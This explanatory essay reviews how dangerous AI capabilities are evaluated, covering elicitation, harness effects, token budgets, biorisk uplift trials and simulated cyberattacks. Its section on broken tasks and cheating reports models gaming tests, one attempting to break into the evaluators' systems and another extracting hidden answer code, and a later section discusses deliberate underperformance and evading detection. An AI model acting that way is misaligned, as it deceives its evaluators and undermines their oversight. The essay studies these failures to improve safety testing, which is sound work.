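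Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. Larger models, from GLM-5.2 upwards, can complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Palisade's success with a 27-billion-parameter model is consistent with these findings, because that model failed in two thirds of its attempts and ran on a powerful processor. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, but this forecast covers only success in simplified tests.

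Researchers may never be able to test the remaining obstacles fully. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible research may be unable to produce highly realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. For example, someone would have to release a self-replicating agent to find out whether it could get past the people defending real networks.

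## When a model fails a test, is it unable or was it prevented?

Evaluators can't test every obstacle in the outside world, but they can remove many of the obstacles in the model or the test. This is called elicitation, and its aim is to get the best performance the model is capable of. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and what it could have scored with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration.

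### Which failures should evaluators correct?

Guidelines from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2024) divide failures into three types. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work for nearly any task. For example, a bug may cut off part of the instructions, or an agent may submit its answer without checking it when it has plenty of budget left. Evaluators should correct these failures even in the final test. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to fix these on a separate set of practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test against the model. The third type is a trade-off, where a fix that helps with one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that runs out of budget because it checks every step would do better by checking less, but might then make more mistakes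 on other tasks. Evaluators may treat trade-offs as either spurious or real failures.

The separate practice tasks help stop evaluators from giving the model part of the answer. Evaluators can put today's date in every prompt because any task might need it, but a hint that helps with only one task supplies knowledge the model didn't have. Similarly, telling the model to break a task into parts only encourages it to use an ability it may have, but listing the parts gives it a plan that a novice attacker might lack.

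METR called its categories informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation with them. One of its options, counting a run with a spurious failure as a success, can overstate the model's ability, since the model might have failed later for a different reason. Rerunning the task avoids this, but rerunning only the failures gives the model extra tries.

A pass rate doesn't show which type of failure occurred, so someone has to read the transcripts of the runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searched 6,390 transcripts for refusals, faulty tool use and other problems. METR suggests another warning sign: if an agent does badly even on easy tasks, the elicitation may be at fault.

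### Refusals

Besides testing helpful-only models, which lack refusal training, evaluators can ask the developer to turn off any filters. In cyber tests it described in August 2026, AISI disabled the developers' filters and gave the models internet access, to match what a capable human attacker could do. AISI noted that the public doesn't get the models in this form.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures a model's willingness, as the share of dangerous requests it answers, separately from its knowledge, as its accuracy on a proxy test of dangerous knowledge, and then multiplies the two. Suppose a model answers 5% of the requests and gets 80% of the proxy questions right, for a score of 4%. Without its safeguards, it might answer 95% of the requests with the same accuracy, for a score of 76%. The difference, 72 percentage points, is called the safety gap. Multiplying the two assumes that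 the model answers dangerous requests as accurately as it answers the proxy questions.

Measuring willingness and accuracy separately also helps to show what the remedy did. If evaluators retrain a model to stop refusing and only its willingness changes, they have removed an obstacle. If its accuracy also rises, the retraining may have taught it something, or the model may have been holding back on the proxy questions too.

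### Missing memory and tools

Much of an agent's success can depend on its harness, also called the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics.

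In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of Sol's low score to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

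OpenAI benefits from blaming the test, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. On the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize published both results on the same day in September 2026. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but with both harnesses at the maximum setting, Astra still scored 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% on Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness.

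The Provider Adapter harness gives the model no information about the games. It only preserves what the model has already worked out, so most of the gap between the scores reflects an impediment in the test rather than an inability to solve the puzzles. The Standard harness still measures how well a model manages when it has to decide what to write down, and it treats all developers' models alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. But the higher score is more relevant for estimating risk, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products.

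ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to write and run code. The model built its own tools for each game, such as a program for solving mazes. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no such tools. This difference matters for comparing the model with people, but less for estimating what an attacker with the same tools could do.

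Many reports, including TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The TNW article also points out that those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Too little time or too few tokens

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process in each run. METR's time horizon, a measure of ability on long tasks, helps show what this limit does (METR, 2026). Researchers define a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, test a model on many tasks, and estimate the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may run for much more or much less time.

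AISI uses a stricter version, which requires success 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' horizon on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

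Plotting a model's score against its token budget can help show whether the budget held it back. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help without some other change. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on the 20-hour attack, apparently because it couldn't do the later steps, while three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. But a score can also level off because of a time limit or poor memory management.

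Some failures persist even with a larger token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten times the usual budget raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points. On a medical benchmark, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On a software benchmark, where evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling that limit added 0.3 percentage points.

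Allowing more tries can also give a model help that a real user wouldn't have. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the main experiment they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because an intruder can see whether an attack has worked. But someone following a laboratory procedure may not learn for weeks that a step went wrong, so a test with this feedback would supply a condition that person lacks.

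Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. Someone who can't recognise the right answer gains little from having it on a list. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Broken tasks and cheating

AISI once set a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration error, so a model's failure at it would be no evidence about the model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model instead tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

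Cheating creates the opposite problem, since a model can pass without the ability the test is supposed to measure. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating, so AISI uses an automated monitor and reads transcripts by hand.

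Cheating made it impossible to get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
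|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. When a model copies a hidden answer, the attempt doesn't show whether the model can solve the task. Counting it as a failure could understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success could overstate it. Leaving the attempt out fits Harding and Sharadin's rule that only genuine attempts count, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

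The first and last figures do set rough limits. If the model had attempted every task honestly, the estimate would probably lie between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours, apart from sampling error and any cheating that METR missed. That range is wide, from a long working day to what Transformer calls nearly seven working weeks.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the developer's own figures and on the trend having continued. The cheating is also evidence of a different ability, since a model that finds and exploits flaws in a test environment may be able to do the same to other software.

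### Deliberate underperformance

A refusal is easy to see in a transcript, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests looking for scores below the trend set by earlier models, or for unexpectedly poor results on easy problems. Neither sign helps much with an ability that nobody knows how to predict.

Redwood Research also doubted that models of the time could underperform in a targeted way. That doubt is less reassuring now, because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its situation and the test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour. But it would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

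Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, training it further by rewarding good performance more than bad. This works only if they can recognise good performance, and it may teach the model a skill instead of revealing one it already had. Redwood Research thinks even GPT-2, a weak model, could probably learn some of the simpler skills in a dangerous capability test if trained on them directly.

One way to tell whether a model is unable or was prevented is to train it on some tasks and test it on others. If a small amount of training on unrelated tasks greatly improves the test score, the model probably had the ability already. If the score improves only after a lot of training on nearly identical tasks, the training probably created the ability. But the more the training tasks differ from the test tasks, the easier it is for a model to perform well in training and still underperform in the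 test.

For some threats, such as theft of the model's weights, it doesn't matter whether training reveals an ability or creates it, because the thief can do the same training. But a customer who can only send prompts can't train the model, so evaluators would overestimate what that customer could do if they counted a skill that their own training created.

### Allowing for the gap

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. Developers can allow for such improvements by acting before the measured score reaches the level they consider dangerous. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards by the time a model's horizon reaches 8 hours, but tests with only 2.5 million tokens. If a larger token budget would multiply the horizon by seven, as in AISI's cyber tests,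 the developer has to act when the measured horizon is just over one hour.

Choosing the margin is difficult. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a margin based on last year's model may be too small for this year's. Developers tend to disclose little about how they set the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for how it accounts for later improvements, noting that the framework mentioned a "safety buffer" without explaining which improvements it covered or how the developer had forecast them.

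AISI is trying to replace such guesses with measurement by looking for "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks, and for ways to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators also check the margin itself. A second team tries to beat the first team's score, and evaluators later compare the forecast with what people actually got the model to do.

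### Could better elicitation always have worked?

Barnett and Thiergart's objection, that better elicitation might have worked, applies to any failed test, and no set of tests can refute it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that there will always be a way to improve a model's performance. Repeated tries alone can improve it substantially. METR's review quotes the example of AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million.

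But a million retries cost money. Google DeepMind handles this by matching the elicitation to what a motivated bad actor would plausibly do. METR's review describes a simple way to include cost, by dividing the price of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $10 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average, assuming the attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise success. Someone with $100 can afford ten attempts, which give an 18% chance of at least one success.

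Redwood Research makes the same comparison with people. A hundred full-time testers are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. They could not match everyone who experiments with a public model, but if those people publish a better technique, the testers can use it to run the tests again. Retesting works while the developer controls the model and can add safeguards, but it helps much less once the weights are public, because the developer can't take them back.

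The reply answers the objection in its general form. Tests can't show that a model can never do something, but a second team could disprove the claim that a small group with a specified budget and today's methods couldn't get the model to do it. An objector then has to identify a method or resource that the testers lacked and the attackers would have, which is often possible. Attackers may have longer to experiment, and prices fall, so a budget that only a government could afford this year may be within a criminal group's reach later. Google DeepMind thinks it is probably too conservative for evaluators to put in more effort than the attacker would, and leaves open how much is enough.

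The reply also covers only misuse, so Barnett and Thiergart's worry about AI systems that act on their own remains.

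## Does a model's knowledge of biology let people do what they could not do before?

A language model can't grow cells or hold a pipette. When the feared harm is a biological weapon, the competence that matters is usually that of a person using the model, and much of what that person needs can't be provided as text. Evaluators still mostly test what the model knows, because it is easy to ask it questions.

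### What the written tests measure

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio developed. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, say it tests how well a model can work out what went wrong in a complicated virology experiment. Its questions often rely on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down or teach, and SecureBio tried to choose questions whose answers aren't on the internet. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

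A METR researcher reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts in early 2025 (METR, 2026). *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that by May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the Beam language model among the best performers on the test, but because of this omission it interprets the score as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Beam answered only the 107 questions without images, out of 279, so its score doesn't cover the whole test.

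Other common tests are further from laboratory work. Ho and Berg compare the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge to a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of tests for AI research assistants, a model has to find errors that the developers planted in published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

### What developers left untested

Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, examined what eight AI developers had published about their biology tests by June 2025. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already outscored human experts on most of the public question sets. Four developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

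The remaining tests were hard to interpret because developers disclosed so little about them. In one trial, Anthropic compared people planning with Claude Opus 4 to people using only the internet, who scored 25%. Anthropic would have counted a fivefold improvement as a significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether scores could go above 100%.

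They identified two conditions that the tests barely covered: somatic tacit knowledge, which is physical skill gained by repeated practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get without attracting attention. As in any bottleneck assessment, a model's low score was therefore reassuring, but a high score was ambiguous because the model's users might still lack the skill or the laboratory.

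Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help. But the tests couldn't rule this out either, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards as a precaution. They also considered the sceptics' two objections weaker than they might appear, because many people already have access to laboratories and virologists don't generally consider physical skill a more important barrier than the others.

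### Ranking the evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence about AI and biological risk, from weakest to strongest: theoretical argument, tests of models on a computer, uplift studies in laboratories, and attacks or near misses. SecureBio does not rank transcripts of a model giving alarming answers separately. They can prove that a model can do something, but SecureBio treats them mainly as a way of presenting other evidence.

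Even an attack might not show whether AI let people do something they couldn't do before. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were almost capable already and got a little help from AI, so investigators would struggle to prove that the attack wouldn't have happened without it.

SecureBio develops tests of models, so it has an interest in defending them. It mainly argues that tests are the best evidence anyone can collect for every new model, and that a low score can help rule out a danger if the elicitation was thorough. It says a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, against millions for a large uplift study. The difference is smaller in METR's estimates, which are $0.4 million for the VCT, $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and $1.9 million for the largest laboratory trial. But running an existing test on a new model is cheap, whereas a new trial takes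 months.

SecureBio proposes using occasional trials to find out which tests predict success in the laboratory. For example, if a model misled people at a particular step, researchers could write test questions about that step and see whether later models make the same mistake. The proposal is sensible, but a newer model's better answer shows only that one cause of failure has been removed.

### The rest of the chain

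Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to what models know about biology. An attacker also needs materials, specialised skills and a laboratory, and has to produce a harmful substance and release it successfully. Information helps mostly in the early stages. They found no study that measured how better access to information affects the later stages, and they recommend analysing the whole process.

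In one early uplift study, small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make dangerous biology widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, included such a group in a study with 45 participants and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a study with 100 participants, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail for anyone to check whether it was significant.

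Peppin and colleagues conclude from this that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a study with 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024.

Their argument about the chain doesn't depend on the age of the models, because a chatbot can't give its user a laboratory, however good its answers become. The argument is less reassuring about people who already have a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. For some of them, information may be the missing condition.

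### Large effects on a computer

A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), found that models help novices a great deal when all the work is on a computer. It compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

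A fourfold gain in accuracy could be a rise from 2% to 8%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how well anyone did. Novices with models scored 28% on the VCT, according to the Hindustan Times article. That is higher than the experts' 22%, but only about half of what the latest models score alone. Zhang likewise found that models alone often beat the novices using them. The novices apparently failed to get the best answers out of the models, or didn't recognise them. A model's own score can therefore be a poor guide to what a novice will achieve with it, even before any laboratory work.

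Safeguards made little difference to these participants. Almost 90% reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage holds in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer. This one, run by the nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

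An independent statistician randomly assigned the 153 participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

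From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus (one not known to cause disease), and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied a full laboratory, safety training and the goal of each task, but no other instructions. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

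Before the trial, the researchers chose as their main measure the share of people who completed the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If models made no difference, the model group would do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time.

The model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group reached the step.

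Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from reducing success by about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6. They estimated a probability of about 86% that models increase success.

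### What nine completions can show

The trial can't show that models don't help, because its result on the main measure depends on very few people. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

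The trial does show that these models didn't make most novices competent. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1% to 13%. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 40% of the model group would succeed.

The later estimate of 1.4 times is the best summary of the average effect, because it uses all the tasks and not just nine completions. But the researchers chose that analysis after the trial ended, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. Even if the estimate is right and applies to the whole sequence, a success rate of 6.6% would rise only to about 9%.

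Nine beginners completed all three tasks within eight weeks, five of them without a language model. So a few beginners can complete these tasks with only the internet and a stocked laboratory, which is less reassuring than the comparison between the groups.

The organisers removed some obstacles an attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project, and the DNA task was simpler than in real research. Other features of the trial made success harder. Participants couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, and they had less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm. METR, in a post by a co-author of the trial, says it is still unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

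### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One possible reason the models didn't help more, despite their knowledge, is that the work takes practical skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they mainly needed to see how experienced people work. Another possible reason is that people used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, so a model could not look at their experiments. But people who used models more were no more likely to keep cells alive.

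The models also gave wrong answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study the DNA task. In that task, people had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any work by hand.

According to the notebooks, 27 people in the model group used the wrong materials in their last attempts, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The original trial data had suggested a higher failure rate at the practical stage, about four in five, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Many people had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

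Of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials, 31 failed because of a bad plan and 17 failed despite a workable one. Both explanations are partly right. The 41% success rate among people with a workable plan probably overstates how well the other 31 would have done with better advice, because people with good plans may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the 31 would have failed anyway.

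Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told reporters for the Hindustan Times article that the models often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong. A novice would have trouble noticing such mistakes, while an expert might have caught them and asked again. This could also explain how a model can score highly on a test written by experts and still be of limited use to a beginner.

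### Would newer models do better?

The trial's findings don't carry over to the models of 2026. For most of the eight weeks, participants used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 became available to them in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, and they expect people to get better at using models and better tools to become available.

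The reanalysis gives a more specific reason. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. If bad plans stopped half of the people who got started, a model that provides good ones could have a noticeable effect. This is still an inference from tests on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues leave laboratory studies with more advanced models to future research, and the 2025 trial remains the main evidence on hands-on work.

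Newer models haven't solved the problem of planning either. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can write complete plans for assembling DNA. Leading models could do many of the individual operations but did not reliably combine them into a working plan. They rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. A typical failed plan was well argued and mostly correct, but it contained mistakes that only someone who already knew the experiment's requirements would see. A novice would probably follow such a plan, though an experienced biologist could repair it.

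Forecasts are another way to judge what a repeat of the trial might find. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
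|---|---|---|
| Assumption behind the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After learning the result, respondents predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions seem low given how fast models are improving, and respondents may have put too much weight on nine completions. However, people who expected a large effect in the original trial were wrong.

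Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the results. It rose to 0.7% when the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. They thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, as one would expect if lack of skill is only one of several things that stop a malicious person from causing an outbreak.

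### Can a chatbot teach tacit knowledge?

Sceptics of AI-assisted biological weapons often appeal to history. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* discusses why states and terrorists have found biological weapons so hard to make. Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, emphasises tacit knowledge and how organisations are run. On this view, a programme can have money, equipment and trained scientists and still fail, because the know-how is held by particular people and can't be passed on in documents.

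The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, which an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes is a small number for such a crowded, enclosed space. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, which also uses the cult as a case study, argues that each step in producing a biological agent requires dozens of small judgements that people learn through repetition and from mentors. Someone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to work out why an experiment had failed, or might never do so.

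Aum's failure is a serious argument against the idea that attackers lack only information. If a wealthy group with its own scientists failed, a student with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed. One reply is that Aum had no adviser that could respond to each failure as it happened, and models are now good at answering questions about failed experiments. A sceptic can answer that the people in Hong and colleagues' trial had such an adviser, and it often misled them.

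The Aum example is also weak evidence about tacit knowledge in particular. The cult might have failed through haste, secrecy or bad management, which a small group with different habits might avoid. The subway attack used a chemical weapon, which the cult did manage to make.

Brent and McKelvey argue in their 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments give a false sense of security when they rely on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also point to past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. If written instructions can replace much of the tacit knowledge, a model that explains and adapts them could help even more.

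The bomber's success shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult technical work that experts would expect to require training. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people who try and give up are rarely studied. He also worked with chemicals, so both sides are using a chemical attack to support a claim about biology. Unlike chemicals, living organisms can die or mutate when someone makes a mistake.

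Brent and McKelvey's best reply is that when a harm could kill very large numbers of people, a barrier that stops most attackers isn't enough. The need for tacit knowledge might stop 95 out of 100 attackers and still leave five. Ouagrham-Gormley's history is good evidence that biological weapons are harder to make than they look on paper, but it can't rule out that some people would succeed with a model's help.

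### Which skills take years?

People disagree partly because they use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They think basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions, or to find the cause of an undocumented failure, can take years.

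Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. As evidence that ordinary laboratory skills are within reach, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year. Most of these people had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures are weak evidence of what someone could learn alone.

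Hong and colleagues' trial is better evidence on that point, and it supports both sides. Participants practised unsupervised for eight weeks. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without models managed it. Measuring small volumes was supposed to be easy, but it went so badly at first that on the second day the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on to the next tasks. Very few participants completed the whole core sequence.

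A model might help with some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. Jia and colleagues distinguish expert judgement that someone could put into words but usually hasn't, physical skill, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. A language model could plausibly supply the first kind, and the VCT is an attempt to test for it. People get physical skill from practice, though videos help. With collective knowledge, good answers won't fix a badly run organisation, so a model may help a large programme with Aum's problems less than it helps one capable person.

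The person a model helps may be a biologist from a neighbouring field, who already has the physical skills, may lack only specialised knowledge, and can spot some of the model's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that such experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues' trial can't test this, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience. METR wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now, but expects these trials to be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research itself could be dangerous.

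## Does success in a simulated cyberattack show that a model could attack defended systems?

Unlike laboratory work, a cyberattack can be carried out by a model itself if it has a computer and the right software. Most of the obstacles it then meets are defenses in the target network, such as locked accounts, up-to-date software, alarms, and people who respond to the alarms. Evaluators choose which of these defenses to include in a test network, so a model may succeed there and still fail against a network with defenses the test left out.

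### A 32-step attack

The simpler tests of hacking are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeds at them 73% of the time. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that these challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

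AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for attackers to practise on. It represents a company network with four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The agent has to explore the network, steal login details and move from machine to machine to steal data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues explain that this takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The agent has a standard set of hacking tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that this attack, the one used in the token-budget experiments, would take a person 20 hours.

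In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. These averages imply that its seven unsuccessful runs averaged only about 18 steps, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs that completed the attack.

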